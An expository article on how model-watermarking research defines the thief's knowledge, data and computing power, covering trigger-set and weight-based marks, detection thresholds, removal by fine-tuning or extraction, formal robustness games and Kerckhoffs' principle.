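# What model watermark threat models assume about the thief's knowledge and resources

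## Model watermarks and what a threat model says about the thief

A model watermark is a hidden mark that a developer builds into a neural network so that they can later show that someone else's model is a copy. Training a good network takes data, computing power and skilled people, but copying one takes only a file transfer. The watermark lets the owner, the party that trained the model, test a suspect model after a theft, but it does not prevent the theft. The thief, the party that holds a copy without permission, wants the test to fail and the model to keep working.

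Whether the owner's test fails depends heavily on who the thief is. A thief who knows how the watermark works and has spare data and hardware is more likely to evade the test than one who has never heard of watermarks, who may use the copy unchanged and be caught. Researchers therefore specify a threat model, which lists what the thief wants, knows and can do. A finding that a watermark "survives" holds only for the thief described in that list, and the lists differ considerably from paper to paper.

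### How a mark works

The owner of an image classifier can watermark it before release by training it to give randomly chosen labels to a secret set of abstract images that show none of its classes. A swirl of colours might be labelled "automobile", for example. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) applied this method with 100 abstract images to classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The marked classifiers gave the chosen label on all 100 secret images, called the trigger set, and classified 93.7 to 93.8 percent of ordinary test images correctly. An unmarked classifier scored 93.4 percent on the test images and gave the chosen label on 7 of the 100 triggers.

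*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang et al., 2021) describes any such scheme with two procedures. Embedding takes a secret key, a message and a model, and returns the marked model. Extraction takes the key and any model, and returns whatever message it finds there. The owner then computes the share of the extracted message that matches the embedded one. If that share is at or above a decision threshold, the verdict is "stolen". In the running example, the key is the 100 images with their labels, extraction means sending the images to the suspect model and recording the outputs, and the matching share is the trigger-set recall. The scheme is the general method, which may well be published, while the key is specific to one owner and one model.

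An honest competitor's classifier will match some of the owner's trigger labels by luck. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) argue that about one in ten will match. The owner drew each trigger image's label uniformly from the ten classes, without reference to the suspect classifier, so each label has a one in ten chance of matching that classifier's output. This holds even for a classifier that puts every abstract image in the class "frog", because only the labels need to be random. An unmarked model should therefore match about 10 of 100 labels, with a standard deviation of 3, and the 7 matches that Adi and colleagues observed are consistent with chance. The argument fails if a dishonest claimant picks the "secret" labels after seeing a model's outputs, so the owner has to register a commitment to the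 key, such as a timestamped hash, before releasing the model.

The threshold then depends on how many false accusations the owner will tolerate. With 50 triggers and ten classes, Poursiami and colleagues require 11 matches to keep false alarms below 1 percent and 14 to keep them below 0.1 percent. They ran 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not carry the key being tested, and the observed false alarm rates were close to the calculated ones. The same calculation for 100 triggers gives 21 matches at the 0.1 percent level. Lukas and colleagues accept a 5 percent false alarm rate and get a threshold of 0.1504 for the Adi scheme on CIFAR-10, which means 16 matches out of 100.

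The random labels affect the threshold. Lukas and colleagues also tested a scheme that covers its trigger images with a secret noise pattern and gives them all the same label, and it needed a threshold of 0.4867. This is probably because an unmarked classifier tends to put similar-looking noisy images in the same class, so its predictions match the assigned label for nearly all of them or nearly none.

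These thresholds are far lower than the one in Adi and colleagues' formal check, which accepts the claim only if the suspect model errs on the triggers no more often than a good classifier errs on ordinary images. For a classifier that is 94 percent accurate, that means about 94 matches. A thief who reduces the number of matches to 50 defeats that check but is still far from defeating a threshold of 16.

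The other common kind of mark is stored in the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) takes one layer and averages its weights over the layer's filters to get a list of numbers (576 in the main experiment). The key is a secret table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the list by the matching row, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A sum of zero or more means 1, and a negative sum means 0. To write the bits, the owner trains the network on a combined loss, E₀ + λEᵣ, where E₀ measures errors on the ordinary task, Eᵣ measures how far the sums are from giving the right bits, and λ sets the balance. A network has so many weights that many settings do the task equally well, and the extra term pushes training towards one that also encodes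 the message. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits with a test error of 7.97 percent, compared with 8.04 percent without the mark.

When the message is a string of bits, an unmarked network matches about half of it by chance, rather than a tenth. In one of Uchida and colleagues' tests, a network without the mark disagreed with the message on 53.1 percent of the bits. Lukas and colleagues set the threshold for the scheme at 0.5798 on CIFAR-10.

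The two kinds of watermark differ in the access the owner needs to check them. The owner can check trigger images through an ordinary query interface, but reading bits requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief running a paid online service will not hand over. The literature calls the first kind a black-box watermark and the second a white-box one, and *VertMark* (2026), a scheme for language models, still divides the field this way. The same terms also describe the thief's access, so the two uses are easy to confuse. A thief with white-box access holds every weight, while the owner may well be limited to sending queries.

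### Two routes for the thief

A thief who holds the weights can change the copy. Fine-tuning continues the training for a while on other data, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Lukas and colleagues also count methods that leave the weights alone and alter each input before it reaches the model, such as blurring the image. All of these start from the marked network, so the thief has to remove or suppress a mark that is already there.

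The alternative is model extraction, in which the thief sends the marked model many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a new network on them. This requires only query access. The new network starts from fresh weights, so bits written into the old weights have no obvious way to transfer. Trigger labels can transfer only if the recorded outputs reflect them, and a thief who queries with ordinary photographs never sees how the model responds to the abstract trigger images. Boenisch (2020) points out in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* that extraction may weaken the mark even if the thief doesn't try to remove it.

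Poursiami and colleagues compared continued training and extraction on the same marked models. They tested hyperdimensional classifiers, which store one very long vector per class and pick the class whose vector lies closest to the input, and used conventional neural networks for reference. Their thief held a fifth of the original training data. After continued training on that data, the two classifier types that had learned the mark well still matched enough triggers for the owner's check to succeed. Extraction with the same data removed the mark from every type of model tested, including the conventional networks, while keeping much of the accuracy.

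### What a threat model has to fix

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against manipulated inputs, divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one a claim of defence is often impossible to falsify or else trivially false. The goal that concerns a watermark's survival is a usable model that the owner's check does not flag. (Some thieves would rather claim the model as their own work, which puts different demands on the scheme.) For the rest, a threat model for watermarks has to settle at least these points:

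- Access to the weights. The thief either holds them or can only send inputs and read outputs. In the second case it also matters how many queries the thief can afford, and whether the outputs are bare class names or a confidence score for every class.
- Whether the thief knows that the model carries a mark at all.
- Whether the thief knows the scheme. A scheme-aware thief can design an attack around its particular weaknesses, which researchers call an adaptive attack, while a scheme-blind thief has to rely on general-purpose methods.
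- How much of the key the thief knows, which could be nothing, a few of the 100 trigger images, or all of it.
- Data. Lukas and colleagues distinguish unlabelled data from the distribution of the model's own task (domain data), the same with labels on up to a third of it, and labelled data from some other distribution (transfer data).
- Computing power. Lukas and colleagues set no limit, but report each attack's running time as a share of the time it takes to train a model from scratch, and call anything under a quarter fast.
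- Other models within the thief's reach. A public pretrained network is the usual case. A more awkward one for the owner is a leaked copy of the same model from before the marking.

Few papers settle all of these. Uchida and colleagues, in the first paper on model watermarking, named two operations that the mark should withstand, fine-tuning and compression. They described fine-tuning as the most likely attack and possibly an unintentional one, so their threat model barely includes a thief. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, use "robustness" for withstanding changes that aren't aimed at the mark, and "security" for resisting someone who knows at least part of the algorithm and wants to remove the mark. Many other authors use "robust" for both, so a reader has to look at the attacks to find out which they mean.

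Recent threat models are more explicit. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies secret query-and-response pairs in language models and makes four assumptions: the scheme is public, the random choices made in using it are secret, the thief has the weights and can do anything with them offline, and the thief has no other model of equal quality. The last assumption is included because a thief who had such a model would gain little by stealing. The threat model sets no limit on the thief's data or computing power. *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assumes the thief lacks only the key. It also tests thieves who know part of the key.

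Boenisch's review lists what the thief might know, from weak to strong: that a watermark exists, the model and its parameters, the watermarking scheme, some or all of the training data, and some or all of the watermark itself or its trigger set. This useful checklist covers most of the points above but omits computing power and auxiliary models. The review discusses the thief's capabilities separately, but mainly covers what queries the thief can send and how much detail the responses contain.

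The bigger difficulty is that a ladder suggests each rung includes the ones below, and these do not. Anyone can read a published scheme without having the weights of a model that uses it, or download CIFAR-10, the training data in the running example, without suspecting that the model is watermarked. "A thief on rung four" could therefore mean several quite different people, so it is safer to state each assumption separately.

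### A robustness claim in full

With the terms in place, the claim that a watermark is robust reads as follows:

> Every model that a thief in class C can derive from the marked one with an accuracy loss of at most ε still matches the embedded mark at or above the threshold θ.

The allowance ε is needed because a thief can always destroy the mark by destroying the model, for instance by setting every weight to zero. Lukas and colleagues set ε at five percentage points. They also note that models trained without access to the marked one must score below θ. Without this second requirement, an extraction procedure that reported a perfect match for every model would trivially satisfy the claim.

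In the running example, suppose the marked classifier is 93.8 percent accurate, ε is five points and θ is 16 triggers. A derived model with 90 percent accuracy and 12 matches refutes the claim. One with 90 percent accuracy and 40 matches does not, even though the thief has removed more than half of the mark. One with 70 percent accuracy and no matches does not refute it either, because it has lost too much accuracy. Changing ε or θ can reverse any of these results, even if the thief stays the same.

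The robustness claim also covers *every* model that the thief could derive, so a single successful attack refutes it. A failed attack rules out only that attack, so experiments can do little more than make the claim more credible by trying many good attacks.

### Which thieves cover which

Results about one thief often carry over to another. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008), a formal study of radio protocols, defines one adversary as stronger than another if it can do everything the other can. A thief who has the weights can also run queries on the copy, so white-box access is stronger than black-box access, all else being equal. Having more data or knowing the watermarking scheme also makes a thief stronger, because a thief can leave any extra resource unused. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems generally, that a capability beyond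 what an attack requires still enables the attack, though perhaps by a different technique.

If ε and θ stay fixed, a mark that is safe against the stronger thief is also safe against the weaker one, because the stronger thief can make every move the weaker one can. For the same reason, the stronger thief can break any mark that the weaker one can. Neither inference works in reverse. A mark's survival against a thief who has never heard of the scheme is no evidence that it would survive one who has read the paper, and a break by a thief who holds half the trigger images doesn't show whether a thief who holds none could also break the mark.

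A thief's strength depends on all the attacks the thief could run, so ranking individual attacks can mislead. In Poursiami and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning thief had the weights and failed, while the extracting thief had only query access and succeeded. The thief with the weights could also have run the extraction, so the watermark is not safe against either of them. If the study had tested only fine-tuning, a reader might have wrongly concluded that the watermark was safe against white-box thieves, and therefore also against black-box thieves, who have less access.

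Some pairs of thieves can't be ranked by strength. A thief with 20,000 photographs and a single graphics card can do things that a thief with 2,000 photographs and a rented data centre cannot, and vice versa, so a result about one implies nothing about the other. A ranking that can leave some pairs unordered is called a partial order. *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers know when they craft inputs to fool a classifier, constructs one for that field.

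Because of these gaps, no single "level of attacker" can sum up how robust a watermark is. Robustness can be reported compactly by naming the strongest thieves the watermark withstands and the weakest thieves who break it, and there may be several of each. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes the first half of such a report for security protocols. In its account, a claim that holds against one adversary also holds against all weaker ones, so the strongest adversaries in the set determine the rest.

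## Why every claim of robustness must limit the thief

Whatever the scheme, one thief has to stay out of the class C in a robustness claim: the one who can train a good model without the stolen one. Papers on watermarking usually deal with this thief in a sentence or two. Written out, the retraining argument runs:

1. A thief with enough labelled data and computing power can train a model from scratch that is as accurate as the owner's and has never carried the mark.
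2. No watermark can prevent this, because the new model does not depend on the marked one.
3. A claim of robustness must therefore cap the thief's data, computing power or both.
4. The cap excludes nobody who matters, because a thief above it would have no reason to steal.

A thief can presumably train a model like the owner's from scratch, since the owner has already done it. No watermark can expose a thief who does this, because the owner's check must not flag honest competitors' models. A rival's own CIFAR-10 classifier matches about 10 of the owner's 100 trigger labels by chance, and so will a classifier that the thief trains from scratch. A check strict enough to flag the thief's model would flag the rival's as well.

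A robustness claim needs a cap on the thief's resources even if it covers only models "derived" from the marked one, which excludes models trained from scratch. A thief can start from the marked weights and train for so long that nothing of them remains, and it is hard to say when the result stops being derived. With a cap on resources, the claim doesn't depend on deciding when that happens.

Cryptographers found the same limit with ordinary software. Nobody can put an irremovable mark on a program whose behaviour others can learn from examples. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) instead gives a scheme for marking pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. No adversary can remove the mark and keep a program that still computes the function on even a small fraction of inputs. An image classifier is very different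 from a pseudorandom function, since its owner obtained it by learning from examples.

The retraining argument rules out only thieves who have both enough data and enough computing power. C can still include a thief with a data centre but no labels, or one with the whole training set but only a laptop. A watermark may still fail against either of them, but the argument doesn't show that it must.

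### Who would still steal

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about motives, that a thief above the cap has no reason to steal. If this claim is false, a cap is still necessary, but some real thieves fall outside every robustness claim.

A threat model that limits only computing power leaves out a thief who has plenty of it but no data. An example is a cloud company that has idle processors but no labelled medical scans, and that gets hold of a hospital's diagnostic model. *SoK* lists collecting, organising and cleaning data as a cost of training separate from computing. Without the scans, the company can't train its own model however many processors it has, so it has a strong reason to steal one.

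A thief with data but little computing power is just as plausible. ImageNet, a standard collection of over 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes, has long been widely available to researchers. A small firm with those images and a single graphics card would avoid a long training run by copying someone else's classifier. A threat model that caps the thief's labelled data does not cover such a firm.

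A competitor may have the data and hardware to train the model but need it in two weeks, when training would take three months. This thief is above both caps and still gains from the theft. Whether they belong to C depends on how the owner words the cap. A limit on running time keeps them in C, because they can't finish a training run before the deadline, but a limit on hardware or budget excludes them.

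*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at around $40 million. A company that could afford that, and had no deadline, would still prefer to copy the model and spend $1 million on removing the watermark. Theft becomes pointless only when acquiring the copy and removing the watermark cost about as much as training a new model. The natural cap on the thief's budget is therefore relative to the cost of training, and a watermark is strong enough if the cheapest way to remove it costs nearly that much.

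### A game the owner cannot win

Adi and colleagues stated the claim as a game. The owner trains a model, draws a key and embeds the mark. The thief, who knows the scheme, then receives the marked model, a commitment to the key, and an oracle that gives the true label of any input. The commitment holds the triggers and their labels in locked form and reveals nothing about them. To win, the thief must return a model that is about as accurate as the unmarked original and fails the owner's check. Adi and colleagues call a scheme unremovable if every thief who runs in polynomial time has only a negligible chance of winning. Cryptographers usually treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

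Under a literal reading of the game, the thief can defeat every scheme. The same paper defines training as a polynomial-time procedure that needs only the label oracle, so the thief can discard the marked model, train a new one and submit that instead. In the running example, the new model would fall far short of the roughly 94 matches that the formal check requires.

Adi and colleagues name retraining and handing in a useless model as two trivial cases that a definition must avoid. They deal with retraining through a property called persistency, which they require of the trigger behaviour itself. Suppose a procedure takes the marked model and the label oracle and, in time t, returns an accurate model without the trigger behaviour. Under persistency, the same procedure must also return an accurate model in time t when it starts from any other model, however bad. So any procedure that removes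 the mark in time t must be a training procedure that gets no real help from the marked model.

The proof also assumes that nobody can produce an accurate model in time t, where t is "a lot smaller" than the time training takes. Suppose a thief could remove the mark in about time t. The proof replaces the locked triggers, one at a time, with locked triggers from an unrelated key. The thief can't tell the difference, so the attack must work without any information from the locked triggers. By persistency, the attack would then turn any bad model into a good one in time t, which the assumption rules out. The theorem therefore applies to thieves who spend far less time than training takes, but not to one who spends, say, half that time.

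The theorem assumes that persistent triggers exist, and Adi and colleagues do not prove that any actual network has them. The proof also takes removal to mean that the thief's model gives the correct label on nearly all triggers, but the owner's check fails much sooner. With an error rate of 6 percent, a thief wins the game by changing seven answers out of 100, but persistency constrains only thieves who have corrected 94 or more. A thief who corrects 50 therefore wins, and persistency does not rule this out.

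In their experiments, Adi and colleagues represented a strong attacker by fine-tuning the marked models with as many examples and as many passes over the data as the original training had used. Anyone with those resources could have trained a model from scratch, so the theorem does not apply to them. The results are evidence only about fine-tuning, so they can't show that the mark is safe from every thief with those resources.

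The paper also mentions that one could instead give the thief unlimited computing power and restrict access to true labels, or combine the two limits. Adi and colleagues chose to limit running time because this is standard in cryptography and fits the tools they borrow from that field. Limiting labels instead looks feasible, at least for proving resistance to removal. That part of the proof requires only that the commitments hide the triggers, and the kind they use does so even against unlimited computation.

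### Capping computation or capping labels

Later threat models limit either the thief's computing power or the thief's labeled data, because a thief without such a limit could train a model instead of stealing one. Yao and colleagues store a string of bits in the weights and use a hash of the owner's secret key to pick which weights carry it. Their thief has the marked model and the original training data and knows which layers hold the mark, but has limited computing power. They call this limit reasonable because a thief with enough computing power "could simply train a new model from scratch". Lukas and colleagues, in *SoK*, give the thief unlimited computing power but true labels for at most a third of the data. With more labels, they argue, the thief would not need to steal a model.

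Training a rival model takes both labelled data and computing power, but each paper limits only one of them. Yao and colleagues' threat model limits computing power, so it excludes a thief with a data centre but no labels. *SoK* limits labelled data, so it excludes a thief with all the labels but only a laptop. Neither thief could train a rival model. Each threat model allows some thieves that the other excludes, so a watermark could be robust in one paper's sense and fail in the other's.

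Which attacks are worth testing also depends on which of the thief's resources is capped. Model extraction takes roughly as much computing as training on true labels, so a tight cap on computing power rules it out. Yao and colleagues consider fine-tuning, pruning, overwriting the mark with another one and forging a key, but not extraction, which is the obvious danger for a mark stored in the weights. The cap on true labels in *SoK* leaves extraction fully available, because the thief can get substitute labels from the stolen model. Such a cap therefore restricts the thief much less than it appears to.

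Either cap must be below what it takes to train a model within ε of the owner's accuracy. Otherwise, the threat model again includes a thief who can retrain. Yao and colleagues' threat model does not quantify "limited". A cap of a third of the labels is specific, but only measurement can show whether it is low enough for a given task.

A threat model that used the argument in full would admit both of these thieves and exclude only those who have everything they need to train a model. Nasery and colleagues come close to this for language models by assuming that the thief has no other model of equal quality. This assumption directly limits how good a model the thief can have without the stolen one, but it doesn't limit the thief's data or computing power. This standard is harder for a watermark to meet, and it is probably the one an owner cares about.

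### Limits on what the thief knows about good text

Developers of open-weight language models publish the weights and the code, so a thief can delete any watermark that sits in the code for choosing words. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) puts the watermark in the weights instead. This watermark is meant to identify machine-written text rather than prove ownership, but a thief who can retrain the model is a threat here too. The paper rules out this thief by assuming that the adversary has limited knowledge of high-quality text, since someone who knew enough could train an unmarked model.

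The scheme changes the model's bias for each token (a word or piece of a word), a number that makes the model more or less likely to produce that token. The owner adds a random amount to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and keeps the list of added amounts as the key. To check a suspect model, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect ones, multiplies each difference by the matching key entry, and adds up the products. A high total means the mark is present.

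After seeing the marked biases, the thief can narrow down the original ones only to a bell curve centred on the marked values, again with standard deviation σ. The thief therefore knows roughly how far the original biases are from the marked ones, but not in which direction.

Let n be the number of tokens, v the step from the marked biases back to the original ones, and u the step the thief takes. The owner's total is ‖v‖² − u·v. The first term is about σ²n. Because the thief chose u without knowing v, the second term is typically only about σ‖u‖ in size. To cancel the first term, u has to be about σn long, while the mark itself moved the biases by only about σ√n. Allowing for lucky guesses, the theorem gives a required length of order n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the thief would have to change the biases several dozen times as much as the owner did, leaving constant factors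 aside. A thief who had the unmarked base model would know v and could remove the mark by setting u = v.

Christ and colleagues assume the bell curve, but a real thief may well know more. For example, the thief could use other published models to estimate which biases are normal for common words. The theorem also measures damage as distance between biases, which is an imperfect measure of how much worse the text gets. Adding the same number to every bias can move them any distance without changing any probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between biases.

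For detection from text alone, the proof covers a thief who changes only these biases, and it requires text in which many different words could plausibly come next. Christ and colleagues argue informally that covering such a thief is enough, and leave a proof for wider changes to future work.

The guarantee is weaker at realistic settings. The bound on the chance of missing marked text is exp(−σ⁴T), where σ is the size of the mark and T is the number of different tokens in the text. With σ = 0.3, the bound is meaningful only from around 125 different tokens, and the vast majority of responses in the experiments had fewer than 100. Christ and colleagues also tested larger marks. When they added noise as large as the mark to a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they still detected more than 80 percent of responses for σ of 0.6 and above. With σ = 1 and noise twice as large as the mark, the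 quality score fell to zero, and they still detected at least 50 percent. These attacks add random noise, but a thief who fine-tunes the model on good text would be a more serious test.

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, agree that the thief's knowledge must be limited but find some of Christ and colleagues' assumptions hard to verify. They rely partly on limiting the thief's computation instead. Their scheme draws fresh noise for every token from a distribution that is hard to tell apart from an ordinary bell curve. An algorithm that removed the mark would indirectly solve a statistical estimation problem for which researchers expect no polynomial-time method. The guarantee covers a thief who has "most of the model" rather than all of it. A polynomial-time limit doesn't by itself exclude retraining, as the game of Adi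 and colleagues shows, so the limit on knowledge must still rule it out.

### Limits on the size of both parties

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, limit the computing power of the owner as well as the thief. They count it as the size of a circuit, roughly the number of elementary logical operations. Their main theorem concerns any classification task that a circuit of size S can learn, and says that at least one of three things exists for it:

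- a watermark, made by an owner of size S, that holds against thieves smaller than about √S/log S;
- a defence, which is a classifier that either answers an attacker's misleading inputs mostly correctly or recognises that it is under attack;
- a transferable attack, which is a set of inputs that look ordinary and mislead every defender up to a certain size.

If the owner performs 10¹² operations, the theorem's watermark is safe only from a thief who performs well under a million. A thief in *SoK*'s "fast" category can use up to a quarter of the training time, which is far above that limit.

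The word "watermark" also has an unusual meaning here. In the definition, the owner publishes a classifier and sends a batch of queries that look like normal inputs. A prover small enough to count as a thief must get too many of them wrong, even when it has the classifier, while some prover of the owner's size must be able to answer them well. This test doesn't identify an owner, because it has no message or list of secret labels that only a copy would reproduce. A small prover fails whether it uses the stolen classifier or one of its own, and a large thief passes. The test measures whether someone has the resources to train a model, so the definition nearly restates the retraining argument. In the example Głuch and colleagues construct, the watermark holds against a thief too small to learn a good classifier alone.

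*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026 version), a follow-up with the same first author, supports this reading. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that with a quadratic gap in size, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, so the theorem doesn't need the watermark option. They also note that the earlier "watermark" can be converted into a transferable attack against the same opponents. They still describe it as a claim of ownership, but hard questions that defeat every small opponent differ from a mark that survives in a copy. Neither theorem guarantees that an owner can mark a given network.

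### Limits on how far the weights may move

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) sets no limit on the thief's data or computing power. The thief may use any method as long as the final weights are within a distance r of the marked ones, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. This excludes retraining from scratch, which will almost certainly produce weights farther away than r.

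The guarantee requires computing trigger-set recall differently. The owner adds random noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights, measures the recall, repeats this many times and takes the median. If the thief moves the weights by less than r, the noisy copies before and after the move overlap enough to limit how far the median can fall. It can't fall below the Φ(−r/σ) percentile of the recalls measured on the marked model, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With r = σ = 1, this is about the 16th percentile. So if 84 percent of the noisy copies of the marked model recall at least half of the triggers, no thief within distance 1 can push the median below half.

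Using CIFAR-10 images with text printed over them as triggers, Bansal and colleagues certified a recall of 100 percent up to a distance of 0.6, 51 percent at 1 and 5 percent at 1.2. Embedding the mark lowered test accuracy from 89.3 to 86.0 percent. Training with more noise (σ = 1.2) raised the certified recall at distance 1 to 98 percent but lowered accuracy further, to 84.2 percent.

This is the only result here that gives numbers for a real network of ordinary size, and the numbers are small. In the first pass over the data, fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by almost 20 at a rate ten times higher. Across attacks, the thief left the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass. Bansal and colleagues reply that a distance above 1.8 is meaningless, because a change of that size can reduce the classifier to guessing. But they get that figure by moving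 the weights in the most harmful direction they can find, whereas a thief picks directions that keep the model working and can go much further.

They concede that such a thief is "not a completely realistic threat model", but defend it as a minimum that any stronger claim must include. That seems right, though the result is modest. The certificate also applies only if the owner can add noise to the suspect model's weights, so it has the same access problem as every white-box watermark.

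Outside the certified region, the evidence is experimental. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median recall was still 100 percent. A stronger attack reduced it to zero by training the copy on the marked model's answers and penalising large weights at first.

### No limit on effort at all

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, states the removal question without reference to a thief. Given a marked network and its triggers, is there a network with at most s units that agrees with the marked one on every ordinary input and gives a different output on at least one trigger? A program that compares two networks can tell whether a candidate qualifies, but Wurm points out that it cannot, on its own, certify that no candidate exists.

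For ReLU networks, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative, a network with the unmarked behaviour always exists if the size limit s allows about one extra unit per layer. Wurm describes the ordinary inputs by a list of linear inequalities, and a trigger, which lies outside them, must violate at least one. An extra unit can output zero wherever that inequality holds and a positive number at the trigger. Units in later layers carry that number to the output, which changes the response to the trigger but not to ordinary inputs. To build a network this way, a real thief would need to know where the triggers are.

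## Should the scheme be assumed public? Kerckhoffs' principle

The caps on data and computing power leave open what the thief knows. Researchers usually start from a rule that they borrow from cryptography.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not need to be secret and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Another was that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs' principle now means that a system must stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key.

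For a model watermark, Kerckhoffs' principle requires the class C in a robustness claim to include thieves who know the scheme, whether or not the owner publishes it. Publishing the scheme doesn't satisfy the principle if C leaves these thieves out. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) points out that designers may keep their algorithm secret, but that the protection this gives is unreliable because nobody can measure it.

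### From photographs to networks

In *Steganography Security* (2018), Ke, Liu and colleagues credit Teddy Furon and co-authors with bringing the principle into data hiding in 2002. In 2005, Cayre and colleagues based a measure of security on it. They assume that the owner marks many photographs or songs with the same key, and that the opponent knows every step of the algorithm, collects marked items and tries to work out the key. If the items carry no information about the key, the scheme is perfectly secure. Otherwise, its security level is the number of items the opponent needs to estimate the key well enough.

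Suppose the owner adds the same secret pattern to N independent items. The smallest possible mean squared error of an unbiased estimate of the pattern falls in proportion to 1/N, so a hundred times as many items can make the typical error ten times smaller. How accurately an opponent can estimate the pattern also depends on whether they have only the marked items or also have the hidden messages or the unmarked originals. An opponent with the originals has no need to clean those items, but can use them to learn the key and then attack others.

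A model thief usually has one marked model, while a music pirate may have thousands of marked songs. This helps the owner only as long as each key marks a single model. An owner who reuses one key for every customer or every yearly release gives thieves more marked models to compare.

Early model watermarking did not follow Kerckhoffs' principle. Adi and colleagues noted in 2018 that Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and another that also adds a term to the training loss, were not designed to resist someone who knew the exact marking algorithm. Adi and colleagues' own removal game gives the thief that knowledge. Experiments were slower to include such a thief, sometimes even when a scheme's definition assumed one. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 11 published schemes, including Adi and colleagues',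 and found that the earlier studies had overlooked adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the scheme.

### Where the scheme ends and the key begins

Ke and colleagues, writing about hidden messages in images, argue that a real key should come mainly or entirely from a random number generator. They don't count the size of the image blocks or the choice of which bits to alter as a key, even though nobody can extract the message without them, because these are steps of the procedure. Without such a restriction, an owner could comply with Kerckhoffs' principle trivially by calling every secret detail part of the key.

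*Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (Kahng and Liu, 2026), which covers chip layouts, offers a more practical test: an opponent with the source code can repeat every deterministic step that doesn't use the key. Suppose a model's owner always marks the layer where marking reduces accuracy least. The thief can look for that layer too, so the owner can't count on keeping it secret. Kahng and Liu derive both the choice of marked objects and their target values from one random 32-byte key.

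Four details of model watermarks are harder to place.

Some schemes keep the marked layer secret, but a network such as ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has only about 50 layers to choose from, which gives less than six bits of secrecy. Yao and colleagues don't count the layer as a secret. *FreeMark* (2024), which reads a mark from a layer's activity without altering the network, names a matrix and a vector as the secret key. It lists the layer and the threshold separately, as inputs to the procedure that generates the key.

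The type of trigger image is part of the scheme. The scheme-aware thief in Lee and colleagues' study knows how the owner makes the trigger images, for instance by printing a logo on photographs, but doesn't have the original photographs or the finished trigger set. If the owner picked one of the 11 schemes in that study, a thief who doesn't know the type has 11 possibilities to consider, or about three and a half bits of uncertainty.

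The embedding strength, such as λ in Uchida and colleagues' loss, isn't part of the key in the usual sense, because the owner doesn't use it to check for the watermark. The thief also doesn't need its exact value, since one of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 would probably be close enough.

A thief can estimate the decision threshold with the same calculation as the owner, or aim to reduce matches to the chance level. But the thief can't count matches without the triggers, so knowing the threshold is of limited use. The owner gains little by hiding the threshold and will have to defend it in any dispute.

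All four should therefore be assumed public. Only the random part of the key remains secret, and it can be very large. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme it is a 256-by-576 table of random numbers, and in Adi and colleagues' scheme it is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible ways to label the 100 triggers.

In some image watermarks, the detector is a trained network with no separate key, so the owner's only secret is the network itself. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) argues that watermarking by default does not follow Kerckhoffs' principle, because giving others a detector helps them remove or forge the mark. If the detector contains a separate key, this objection is about sharing the key, which the principle allows the owner to withhold. The objection is serious for schemes without a separate key. According to *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion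 Models from First Principles* (2026), the lack of secret keys has led to trivial vulnerabilities in state-of-the-art schemes that mark finished images.

### Keys with few plausible values

A random key is not enough if there are few possible keys. Suppose the owner in the running example makes the 100 abstract images and their labels with a published program that starts from a secret four-digit number. This scheme nominally satisfies the principle, since everything except the number can be public. But a thief with the program can generate all 10,000 trigger sets and run them through the stolen model. That takes a million predictions, or about 17 minutes at a thousand images per second. Wrong numbers give about 10 matches and the right one gives nearly 100, so the thief can tell which number is right.

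*Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) measures this weakness with an effective key length. If a random guess at the key gives access to the watermark with probability P, whether or not it matches the true key, the effective length is −log₂ P bits. In one example, the embedder hides a bit by rounding a signal value to one of two interleaved grids, and the key is the grids' secret offset. The offset can take infinitely many values, but any guess within a quarter of a step of the true value is enough to read the bit correctly. A random guess therefore works half the time, and the effective length is one bit.

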